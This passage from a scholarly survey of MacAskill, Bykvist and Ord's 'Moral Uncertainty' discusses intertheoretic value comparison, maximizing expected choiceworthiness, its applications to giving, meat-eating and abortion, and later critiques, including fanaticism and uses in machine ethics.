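MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are easy, and that hard cases show only that others fail. Suppose two forms of utilitarianism differ only in whether animals count. Saving a human life is surely equally important on both. People also compare moral views in ordinary conversation, as when someone says that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. A skeptic could answer that Laura has only moved stealing lower in her ranking of acts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord respond that rankings alone could not explain why it seems sensible to avoid factory-farmed chicken when one is unsure whether animals count.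 Hedden rejects this kind of hedging too, so the response will not persuade him, but he still has to explain away a common intuition.

### Comparing theories by their structure

One way to defend comparison is through what MacAskill and colleagues call structural accounts, which match theories by some feature of their numbers, such as the distance between the best and worst options. Variance voting would be a structural account if it were a claim about how theories really compare, rather than a fallback for theories that aren't comparable. Structural accounts make all interval-scale theories comparable and prevent any of them from swamping the rest.

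Their weakness is that they ignore what the theories are about. Suppose, in the case of the two forms of utilitarianism, that the one that includes animals values an animal's life at half a human's. On the natural comparison, a world of 100 humans scores 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals leaves the score at 100 on the humans-only theory and raises it to 500 on the other. Equalizing the ranges shrinks that 500 to 100, so the 100 humans are worth only 20 on the theory that includes animals, even though the two theories agree about the value of humans.

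Meursault's loss of faith in morality raises a similar problem. He decides that art has no value, then that other people's interests give him no reasons, and finally that even his own happiness is worthless. We would naturally say that he sees less and less value in the world. But on a structural account, the things he still values must become more important to compensate for each loss, until he gives up the last one and all the value disappears at once.

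Structural accounts also ignore a person's other moral beliefs. Abel is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both matter, but he is certain of the rate at which they would trade off if both did. He uses that rate to compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only accomplishment. Beth has the same doubts, but she is certain that the two values would be incomparable even if both mattered. Abel and Beth both seem reasonable, yet a structural account would set a rate for each of them regardless of these beliefs.

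The most important objection for the rest of the chapter is that two theories can rank everything identically and still differ in how much is at stake. Sophie starts out believing that her relationships give extra value to the welfare of her family and friends, then decides that everyone's welfare counts equally. She might conclude that relationships add nothing, so her family matters less than she thought, or that she is related in the morally important way to everybody, so strangers matter more than she thought. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call the first view Benthamite utilitarianism and the second kinship utilitarianism, which they describe as an amplified version of the first. The views give different reasons for saving a life, and Sophie could fittingly feel disappointed by the first and newly connected to strangers by the second. If she has 20% credence in one of these views and 80%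 in a non-consequentialist theory, MEC will favor the utilitarian option more often if the view is kinship utilitarianism.

### Common ground and blame

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli both suggested finding a pair of options whose difference in value two theories agree on, and using that difference as the shared unit. The prioritarian example refutes Sepielli's version, because the same test produces two exchange rates, and he has withdrawn the proposal. He also suggested defining the unit by a paradigm, such as the difference in value between listening to music and killing for fun, much as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. But egoists and utilitarians disagree about the size of that difference, and any other pair of options is likely to have the same problem.

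Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for classes of theories that share principles strong enough to support comparison. If beauty has value on two theories, for example, a person should assume that it provides equally strong reasons on both unless she can explain a difference. MacAskill and colleagues test this on someone with three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth one of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth one of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two of pleasure. If each value stays constant across theories, a unit of pleasure must be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney can say that this person is irrational unless she can explain the discrepancy. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, because a skeptic denies that anyone must have beliefs about comparisons.

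The objection is fair if Tarsney's account is meant to explain what makes comparisons true. As advice about which comparisons to accept, though, his approach is close to that of MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord. They say Sophie should change her beliefs as little as possible when she gives up her partiality, which is why they think she should not suddenly value strangers a million times as much as before.

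Ross's other proposal is to infer how theories compare from judgments about which one it is appropriate to follow. If it is appropriate to follow a theory with 10% credence over a rival with 90%, then the gap between the options must be at least nine times as large on the less likely theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that we make such judgments because we already see how much is at stake. Sepielli has also suggested measuring an act's wrongness by how disposed a person would be to blame someone for it. But some people are not much inclined to blame others, whatever morality requires. Measuring how much blame would be fitting avoids that problem but leaves unexplained where the precise degrees of blameworthiness come from.

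### A universal scale

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend an account that draws on a debate about mass. Comparativists think that facts about mass are fundamentally facts about which objects are heavier than which. Absolutists think that each object has a mass of its own, which explains those relations. Only absolutists can make sense of a world just like ours except that everything is twice as massive. Brent Mundy worked out an absolutist theory in 1987, and MacAskill and colleagues propose the same for choiceworthiness. If each option has a degree of choiceworthiness as an intrinsic property, one theory can attribute twice as much of it to every option as another theory does, even though the two rank all gambles alike. On this view, a theory consists of more than its ranking, and its unit of choiceworthiness is not arbitrary.

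This account explains what would make a comparison true, but not which comparisons are true. For that, MacAskill and colleagues say people should use the ordinary methods of ethics. "Prioritarianism" names infinitely many theories that differ only in amplification, and a person should divide her credence among them using intuition and argument. She can dismiss a version on which a year of healthy life for someone in a rich country matters a million times as much as utilitarians think.

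That answers the charge that comparison is meaningless better than it answers the complaint that comparison is hard. Someone might give equal credence to the exchange rates of 9 and 16.5. If she is sure how much a utilitarian unit is worth on the universal scale, a prioritarian unit is worth 12.75 utilitarian units on average. If she is instead sure how much a prioritarian unit is worth, it is worth about 11.6 times the average value of a utilitarian unit. The discrepancy is small here, but it grows with the range of rates she considers. So she needs a view about where each theory lies on the scale, and intuition offers little help with that.

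Swamping also remains. If total utilitarianism and a view that counts only present people agree about the 7 billion now alive, the expected tens of trillions of future people will settle most long-term decisions, even for someone who finds total utilitarianism unlikely. MacAskill and colleagues accept this. When Edward Teller raised the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, nobody would have concluded that the end of the world must be less bad because it dominated the calculation. They treat fanaticism, the remaining worry about tiny credences in enormous stakes, as a problem for decision theory in general.

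The universal scale requires moral properties that exist independently of what anyone thinks, so it appeals mainly to moral realists. By contrast, *Moral Uncertainty, Metaethics, and Natural Law* concludes that theories cannot be compared if moral realism is true, but can in principle be compared if moral constructivism is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord concede that their account holds only on a particular view of what morality is.

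Non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgments are not beliefs but something more like desires, have trouble explaining moral uncertainty. A person can be almost sure that one act is slightly wrong and merely suspect that another is gravely wrong, so certainty and importance vary independently. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that a desire's strength cannot represent both. In chapter 7, MacAskill and colleagues reject several solutions. On Michael Ridge's account, certainty depends partly on how strong a general moral desire is relative to a person's other desires, so falling in love could make her less certain about ethics. Sepielli appeals to degrees of "being for" blaming an act, but depression could weaken that attitude without weakening anyone's convictions. Bykvist and Olson had argued earlier that his proposal shares many of its rivals' faults. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*,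 answers Smith by treating moral doubt as a conflict between desires, like that of Sartre's student, who wanted both to fight the Nazis and to stay with his mother. This gives desires another dimension besides strength, but people can feel torn and still be sure what they ought to do. Makins also sets aside, as unrealistic, people who assign credences to whole moral theories, as MEC requires.

### From Singer's argument to giving

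Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence and Morality* that failing to donate to poor countries is as wrong as letting a child drown in front of you. Suppose Kate has 20% credence in his view and 80% in common-sense morality. She runs a 20% risk of doing something that wrong if she keeps her money, but risks only an unnecessary sacrifice if she gives. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think she should donate, and that even a moderate credence in Singer's view seems to support giving away a substantial share of one's resources.

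The argument is stronger for a first gift than for giving away much of one's income. MacAskill and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that about $3,200 could do as much good as saving a life. Suppose the gain in choiceworthiness from giving this sum if Singer's view is right is a hundred times the loss if the common-sense view is right. Then MEC favors giving as long as Kate's credence in Singer's view is above about 1%. If the gain is only ten times the loss, the threshold is about 9%. Each further $3,200 is a bigger sacrifice because she has less left, so the threshold keeps rising. If her credence in Singer's view is modest, she should stop well before Singer would.

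Some plausible moral views give the interests of family and friends more weight than those of strangers, and hardly any give them less. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord infer that even someone who favors impartiality should give her family's interests a little extra weight. Some of the money that Kate does not donate may therefore serve a moral purpose as well as her own comfort. For the same reason, they give extra weight to people who are badly off, to relieving suffering, and to knowledge, art and nature.

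### Meat and abortion

Earlier writers used quick arguments of this kind mainly against eating meat and abortion. They compared both to speeding around a blind corner. The driver probably won't hit anyone, but a small chance of a terrible result outweighs a slightly faster trip. Ted Lockhart thought such reasoning made much of the philosophical debate about abortion unnecessary for practical purposes. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord disagree because they think these arguments leave out moral reasons on the other side and assume one way of comparing theories.

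The case against meat assumed that no plausible view condemns a vegetarian meal. But buying meat leads farmers to raise more animals, and cows and sheep may have fairly good lives. Total utilitarians think it is good to create any life worth living, while others think it is good only if the life is above some higher critical level. A person with equal credence in the total view and in a critical level of 10 should use a critical level of 5. If a cow's life is above that level, there is a moral reason to buy beef. MacAskill and colleagues do not extend this to factory-farmed chickens, for which they think the case against meat is basically right.

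Cost is another moral consideration. If a strict vegetarian diet costs $1.53 a week more than eating whatever is cheapest, the extra cost over forty years is roughly the $3,200 needed to save a life. The extra cost counts against vegetarianism only for someone who would donate the savings.

In the abortion case, Isobel is twenty weeks pregnant and thinks it unlikely that the fetus has a right to life. The quick argument is that she should still continue the pregnancy and choose adoption, despite the considerable burden on her, because abortion risks being a grave wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that having a child carries moral risks as well. Some people think the world is overpopulated, that each additional person harms animals and the environment, or that life usually contains more bad than good. The time and money spent on a child could also help people in extreme poverty instead.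 Other views count creating a happy person as a further reason against abortion. Her decision therefore depends on how much credence she gives each of these views.

Even with the options and credences settled, the choice of comparison can reverse the verdict. Suppose that ordinary morality gives human welfare 10,000 times the weight of animal welfare, and Harry wonders whether the two matter equally. That could be because animals matter far more than he thought, or because humans matter far less. In the book's simplified numbers, which include his enjoyment of the meal, his options look like this:

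| Option | Ordinary morality | Equal, with animals raised | Equal, with humans lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Eat vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

If the only alternative to ordinary morality is the view that raises animals, Harry should avoid chicken once his credence in that view passes 0.9%. If the only alternative is the view that lowers humans, his credence in it must be almost 99%. But most people in his position should probably have some credence in both views, and then the one with higher stakes tends to determine which meal is better. For example, with 90% credence in ordinary morality, 9% in the view that lowers humans and 1% in the view that raises animals, the vegetarian meal is still better. MacAskill and colleagues find this plausible to some extent, though they worry about relying on very small credences. Having some credence in both views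 makes the quick argument about chicken more robust than their table suggests.

They make the same point about killing and letting die. If Isobel doubts that there is a moral difference between the two, she may suspect that letting die is as bad as she thought killing was, or that killing is only as bad as she thought letting die was. Only the first suspicion would affect her choice much, because it would make the good she could do with her money the largest consideration. It would also strengthen Kate's reasons to donate, which the second would not.

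MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord conclude that moral uncertainty alone does not settle whether eating meat or abortion is appropriate, and they do not conclude that either is. They think practical ethicists should argue about credences and comparisons between theories as well as about which view is best. The discussion assumes that every theory has an interval scale and can be compared with the others, so it does not cover theories that only rank options.

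### The value of moral information

If these decisions depend so heavily on credences, it may be worth paying to improve them. MacAskill and colleagues define moral information as any argument, experience or intuition that should change a person's credence in some fundamental moral claim. They value it the way economists value a weather forecast. Suppose Jonny can rent a beach stall for $10. He will earn $50 from ice cream, before rent, if it is sunny and nothing if it rains. If sun and rain are equally likely, he gains $15 on average by renting. If he could learn the weather first, he would rent only on a sunny day and gain $20 on average, so a perfect forecast is worth $5 to him.

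Moral information likewise has a value equal to the expected choiceworthiness of choosing after receiving it minus that of choosing now. For information I that could turn out in several ways Iⱼ, this is

Σⱼ C(Iⱼ) · maxₐ Σᵢ C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ) · CWᵢ(A) − maxₐ Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) · CWᵢ(A)

where maxₐ means the value of the best available option A. If Susan could learn the truth about chimpanzees before using her drug, she would get 50 or 100 with equal probability, or 75 on average. Splitting the drug now gives her 73.5, so the truth is worth 1.5. It is worth so little because splitting already protects her from a serious mistake. If she could not split the drug, the same knowledge would be worth 25.

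In the book's main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give. The Against Malaria Foundation can provide a year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. For every $100, a campaign for cage-free eggs can move 3,800 hens out of cages for about a year each. She is 99% sure that this has no value and gives 1% credence to the view that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen. The campaign's expected value is equivalent to 38,000 healthy human years, so she should fund malaria prevention.

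But if she learned that the hens do matter, the campaign would be worth 3.8 million years, or 3.7 million more than the malaria grant. A 1% chance of that gain is worth 37,000 years, which the malaria charity could provide for $3.7 million. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer, on top of her $10 million. If the $10 million had to cover both the research and the grant, she could spend up to $2.7 million of it on the research. The figures are partly invented and hold the value of a human year constant, which is one of the comparisons chapter 8 leaves open. Still, they support the complaint that foundations spend almost nothing on moral questions before choosing a cause.

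MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the same method to young people who could study ethics before choosing a career. Someone with forty working years who faced options like the foundation's could spend almost eleven of those years finding the answer and still break even. The last chapter of MacAskill's thesis, on the value of moral philosophy, covers a related subject.

However, few people can expect to be certain after eleven years of philosophy, and partial answers are valuable only if they might change a decision. The foundation should switch its funding from malaria prevention to hens once its leader's credence that hens matter passes about 2.6%. A study with a 10% chance of raising her credence to 10%, and a 90% chance of reducing it to zero, would be worth 28,000 human years, or $2.8 million. A study that would leave her credence at either 2% or zero would be worth nothing, because she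 would fund malaria prevention either way.

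## Reviews, objections and uses since 2020

In *William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Moral Uncertainty*, Rosenqvist (2024) called the chapter on moral information "eye-opening" and recommended the whole book as a clear introduction. In a long review for the Effective Altruism Forum, Fin Moorhouse called the book excellent and thought it had significant practical implications for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.

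Rosenqvist adds the example of former neighbors who wanted to kill the nearly tame rats in their street. Suppose they were 99.9% sure that rats have no moral standing. They would never have put out poisoned bait with a 0.1% chance of killing a child, and he thinks the two risks are comparable. They are comparable only if a rat with moral standing would matter about as much as a child, so even this simple case depends on a comparison between moral views.

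### Revising theories to fit the rule

Rosenqvist mainly questions whether MEC needs the Borda Rule. Some moral claims are too vague to use, such as the claim that humans and animals should be treated differently in some contexts. A person who finds this claim plausible should make it more precise or ignore it, and nobody would redesign MEC to accommodate it. Rosenqvist suggests treating ordinal theories the same way. Their supporters would have to revise them to fit MEC, which would keep the account simple enough for people to use.

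But an ordinal theory is not vague in this way. If Kant's ethics is ordinal, there is no fact about how much better one option is than another, so a revision cannot uncover one. Someone who adds this information has replaced the theory with another, in which she may have no credence.

The revision could also decide the outcome. If Julia, the judge, scores each theory's options 3, 2 and 1, then under MEC she should order a retrial. If she scores utilitarianism's options 900, 2 and 1, she should convict. Spacing the scores evenly, the obvious way to avoid favoring a theory, gives the same ranking as the Borda Rule. Rosenqvist's proposal therefore works best for theories whose supporters already have some idea of the gaps between options but have not spelled them out.

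Makins wants to change the inputs instead. He points out that the Ten Commandments do not even rank options, so neither the Borda Rule nor MEC can handle them. But someone can suppose that lying is absolutely forbidden and ask how much, all things considered, she would then want to tell a friend the truth about his terrible singing. This approach covers more moral views than the book's methods. It is less helpful to a fully conscientious person, who wants her desires to match morality, because the commandment does not specify how strong those desires should be.

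### Plans that every theory rates worse

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, has an argument against every rule that avoids comparing theories, including the one he used to defend. Suppose a person has 50% credence in each of two theories, T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not for which one. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory to 60%. She will then choose between two options, which also depend on what the paper supports:

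| The paper supports | Credence in T1 and T2 | Value of "up" | Value of "down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 60% and 40% | 5 on T1, 1 on T2 | 4 on each |
| T2 | 40% and 60% | 1 on T1, 5 on T2 | 4 on each |

Whatever the paper supports, "up" is best on the theory she then finds more likely, so My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option both choose it. The Borda Rule also chooses it, by 20 points to −20. Variance voting does too, because with two options, equalizing the variances makes the gap between the options the same size on both theories.

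Before she reads the paper, she can calculate the expected value of planning to choose "up". If T1 is true, the paper has a 60% chance of supporting it, so the plan's expected value on T1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4, whereas always choosing "down" guarantees 4. The figures on T2 are the same. She can therefore be certain that, whichever theory is true, her plan is worse in expectation than always choosing "down". This calculation doesn't require comparing T1's units with T2's, so skeptics about such comparisons cannot dismiss it for relying on them.

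It may seem odd that her options depend on the paper's conclusion, so Gustafsson gives a second version in which a random event, independent of the paper, determines them. "Up" is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2 in one choice, and 1 on T1 and 7 on T2 in the other. "Down" is always worth 6. If her credence again rises to 60%, following any of these rules is worth 5.3 on each theory, while always choosing "down" is worth 6.

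She could avoid the loss by settling on a plan and sticking to it. In the first example, the plan of always choosing "down" wins if she applies the Borda Rule to her four possible plans before she reads the paper. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore moral evidence when it arrived, and that her choice would depend on options she could no longer reach. He sees no reason why her position before reading the paper should determine her later choices in this way.

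MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord wrote before this argument appeared, but they question a related one, in which a person loses value through a series of trades. They cite Arif Ahmed, who thinks that someone who foresees such a series can regulate her choices to avoid the loss. Gustafsson thinks that a very minimal form of backward induction, or reasoning from the last choice to the first, defeats this reply. Ahmed's reply also does not help much against the newer argument, because the person in it makes only one choice after reading the paper and so has no later trades to anticipate.

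The argument is a serious problem for Narrow variance voting, which rescales the theories for each new choice. A Broad version would fix each theory's scale once and then behave like MEC. As long as the exchange rates between theories stay the same, MEC never requires a plan that every theory rates worse than another. But the Broad version needs the book's measure of options, because the variance of an unbounded theory such as total utilitarianism is otherwise undefined. Gustafsson cites Pivato's complaint, in *Moral Uncertainty, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord* (2021), that the book neither motivates nor justifies its measure. MacAskill and colleagues' tentative preference for Narrow methods is therefore harder to defend than it was in 2020, but the Broad version isn't ready to replace them.

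Gustafsson does not think the book's universal scale makes comparisons any less arbitrary. The standard arguments for utilitarianism support its amplified versions equally well, so he sees no reason to have more credence in one version than in another. This goes slightly too far. MacAskill and colleagues think that Sophie's reason for giving up her partiality toward her relatives can favor one version. Benthamite utilitarianism fits better if she wanted a simpler theory, and kinship utilitarianism fits better if she came to think it arbitrary which people she is related to. However, she can use reasons like these only to compare a new theory with one she already held. They don't help someone choosing between utilitarianism and a theory of rights.

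Even so, Gustafsson concludes that MEC might be the best approach available. A person who keeps to the same exchange rates, even arbitrary ones, at least avoids plans that are worse on every theory. The alternative he mentions is that rationality requires moral certainty, which would not help anyone who is uncertain.

### Fanaticism

Using MEC carries the risk that a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes will decide everything. In chapter 6 of the book, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory on which no consequences could justify a lie. If lying is infinitely bad on the absolutist theory, then under MEC he should not lie, even if his credence in that theory were one in a trillion.

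Jacob Ross, who raised the problem in 2006, suggested either accepting this conclusion or giving such theories no more than infinitesimal credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both suggestions. If Doug had zero credence in absolutism, no evidence could change his mind, yet he should change it if all his intellectual peers came to believe in absolutism after long reflection. They think even infinitesimal credence is overconfident, given that Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe may have held such views. Accepting the conclusion does not work either, because Doug should also have some credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some of being infinitely wrong, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

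MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's main answer to the fanaticism objection is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. For example, there is some chance that an infinitely good heaven exists and that only churchgoers can enter it. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too, though they admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks fanaticism is a special defect of MEC, but people who want to use MEC now still have no rule for these cases.

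They also suggest two ways to handle Doug's own case. The first is to treat absolutism as an ordinal theory, so that the Borda Rule applies and his 99% credence in utilitarianism prevails. The second is to match the theories by the wrongness of lying instead of the value of a life. Lying is then about equally bad on both theories, while saving lives matters far more than that on utilitarianism and only breaks ties on absolutism. MacAskill and colleagues find this comparison less natural, but Doug need not be confident in it. By their calculation, he should lie as long as his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. In the original story, a lie is only a thousandth as bad as saving ten lives is good, which would lower the threshold to 1/999.

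Neither suggestion helps when the stakes are finite but very large. Makins points out that MEC does give an answer in such cases, but that its sensitivity to stakes often makes the answer counterintuitive. The same sensitivity that lets Susan hedge between her two patients also lets an unlikely theory with very high stakes determine what MEC recommends.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define the problem formally. They imagine a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. One contains a collapsed person, and the other has a 50% chance of containing four residents.

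| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right, contrary to the theory with 99% of the credence. Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, for any set of theories and actions, it is possible to add new theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the ranking of the actions. They prove that MEC is k-fanatical however small k is.

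They propose two alternatives. For each option, a trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest scores, up to a chosen share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. It resists being dominated by theories whose total credence is no more than that share. The other rule picks the option with the highest credence-weighted median score and is not fanatical at all. Under both rules, the robot goes left.

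Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect on the median. In Susan's case, this defeats most of MEC's purpose. If she is 51% sure that chimpanzee welfare has no value, using the median would require her to give the whole drug to Anne and let Charlotte die, as My Favorite Theory would. With a trimmed mean that leaves out 10% at each end, she would still split the drug.

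However, the trimmed mean has a flaw of its own, because it leaves out whole theories. Suppose the share is 30%:

| Theory | Credence | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 30% | −10 | −3 |
| T2 | 35% | −5 | −4 |
| T3 | 35% | 10 | 11 |

For A, the rule drops T1, which gives the lowest score, and averages the other two scores to get 2.5. For B, the highest and lowest scores both come from theories with 35% credence, so the rule drops nothing and B gets 1.55. A wins even though B scores higher on every theory. The rule would avoid this if it trimmed exactly 30% of the credence from each end, counting part of a theory where necessary.

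A more basic drawback is that both rules need more comparability than MEC does. Adding 1,000 to all of a theory's scores never changes MEC's ranking, but it can change which score is the median. People who use these rules must therefore compare how good options are across theories, as well as how large the gaps between options are.

### Infectious incomparability

Some theories hold that certain options cannot be compared. For example, there may be no fact about whether it is better to be an excellent clarinetist or an excellent philosopher. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord deal with mild cases by considering every consistent way of filling in the missing comparisons. One option is more appropriate than another if it has higher expected choiceworthiness on all of them. They can accept that this leaves some pairs of options unranked.

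Radical cases are more worrying. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.01% credence in a view on which nobody's welfare is comparable with anyone else's. She can either save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. One way of filling in the comparisons missing from the second view makes preventing the headache a trillion times as choiceworthy as saving the lives. The two options are then unranked, even though the decision is obvious and she has only a tiny credence in the second view.

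MacAskill and colleagues reply that there is no reason to put these invented numbers on the same scale as utilitarianism. They instead give the two views equal variance, so that a trillion on the second view counts for no more than a hundred lives on utilitarianism. Saving the lives then has the higher expected choiceworthiness, however she fills in the comparisons.

This works for the three options in the book's example: saving the lives, preventing the headache and doing nothing. But suppose she could also kill ten million people. That option increases the spread of utilitarianism's scores so much that rescaling them almost eliminates the gap between saving the lives and preventing the headache. On the least favorable way of filling in the comparisons, the 0.01% view then outweighs utilitarianism by about ten to one, and the options are unranked again. Adding an option that nobody would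 choose thus brings the problem back, much as in Tarsney's objection to Narrow variance voting.

Tarsney also asked MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord about someone torn between classical utilitarianism and a theory that adds beauty as a second value, wholly incomparable with pleasure. The two theories surely agree about pleasure, so treating them as having no common scale seems wrong. MacAskill and colleagues are not fully convinced that it is wrong, but they suggest that equal variance could also be used to weigh incomparable values within a single theory.

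Côté's *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (2023) takes the difficulty further. Its results imply that expected choiceworthiness is undefined under very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross argue that the dominant views cannot handle credence in indeterminate theories. They also think these views demand too much and leave no room for supererogation (doing more good than duty requires). On their alternative, an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to some permissible set of preferences.

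MEC is open to the charge about supererogation because it counts only the options with the highest expected choiceworthiness as appropriate. If Kate should give $3,200 under MEC, giving less is a mistake, even if most of her credence is in a morality that makes such gifts optional. Defenders of MEC answer that choiceworthiness takes into account all of her reasons, including her own interests. Sung argues in *Supererogation, Suberogation, and Maximising Expected Choiceworthiness* that this answer creates a further problem for MEC.

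### Uses in machine ethics

Computer scientists have used the framework mainly to decide how a machine should act for people who disagree about ethics. Szabo and colleagues trace this work back to Kyle Bogosian's 2017 proposal and to Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman's 2021 paper on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* examines Borda voting for AI systems that serve societies with many values.

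In this setting, credence often means the share of people who support a theory. Fanaticism then looks undemocratic as well as unreasonable, because 1% of the public could overrule everyone else. But a popular theory may be improbable, so the book's arguments about how a conscientious person should act on her own beliefs do not automatically carry over.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let circumstances change these weights. Their robot is now in a burning hospital in a country under blockade, and can save either scarce insulin in the room on the left or an unconscious patient in the room on the right. It starts with 60% credence in act utilitarianism, under which it judges each act by its consequences, and 40% in two-level utilitarianism, under which it follows a rule if it has one for the situation and otherwise calculates consequences.

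The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its score depends on such a prediction. They then rescale the credences so that they sum to 100%. For the insulin, both scores depend on predictions, so the credences stay at 60% and 40%. For the patient, the two-level theory can rely on its rule about saving lives, so its credence rises to 87%.

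| Theory | Credence for left | Score for left | Credence for right | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 60% | 1 | 13% | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 40% | 4 | 87% | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

MEC now favors the patient, although both theories favor the insulin. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of rules if context can adjust credences separately for each action. They do not see this as a fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox. In Berkeley's admissions figures, for example, women did better than men within departments but worse overall, because more of them applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

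The comparison is not convincing. The Berkeley averages differed because men and women applied to different departments, whereas here the same two theories apply to both rooms. An unreliable forecast about the blockade is a reason to be less sure how many lives the insulin would save. That uncertainty is about the facts, so it belongs in the theories' scores, which might then be higher for the patient. If each theory keeps a single credence for all the options, as in the book, MEC can never choose an option that every theory scores below another.
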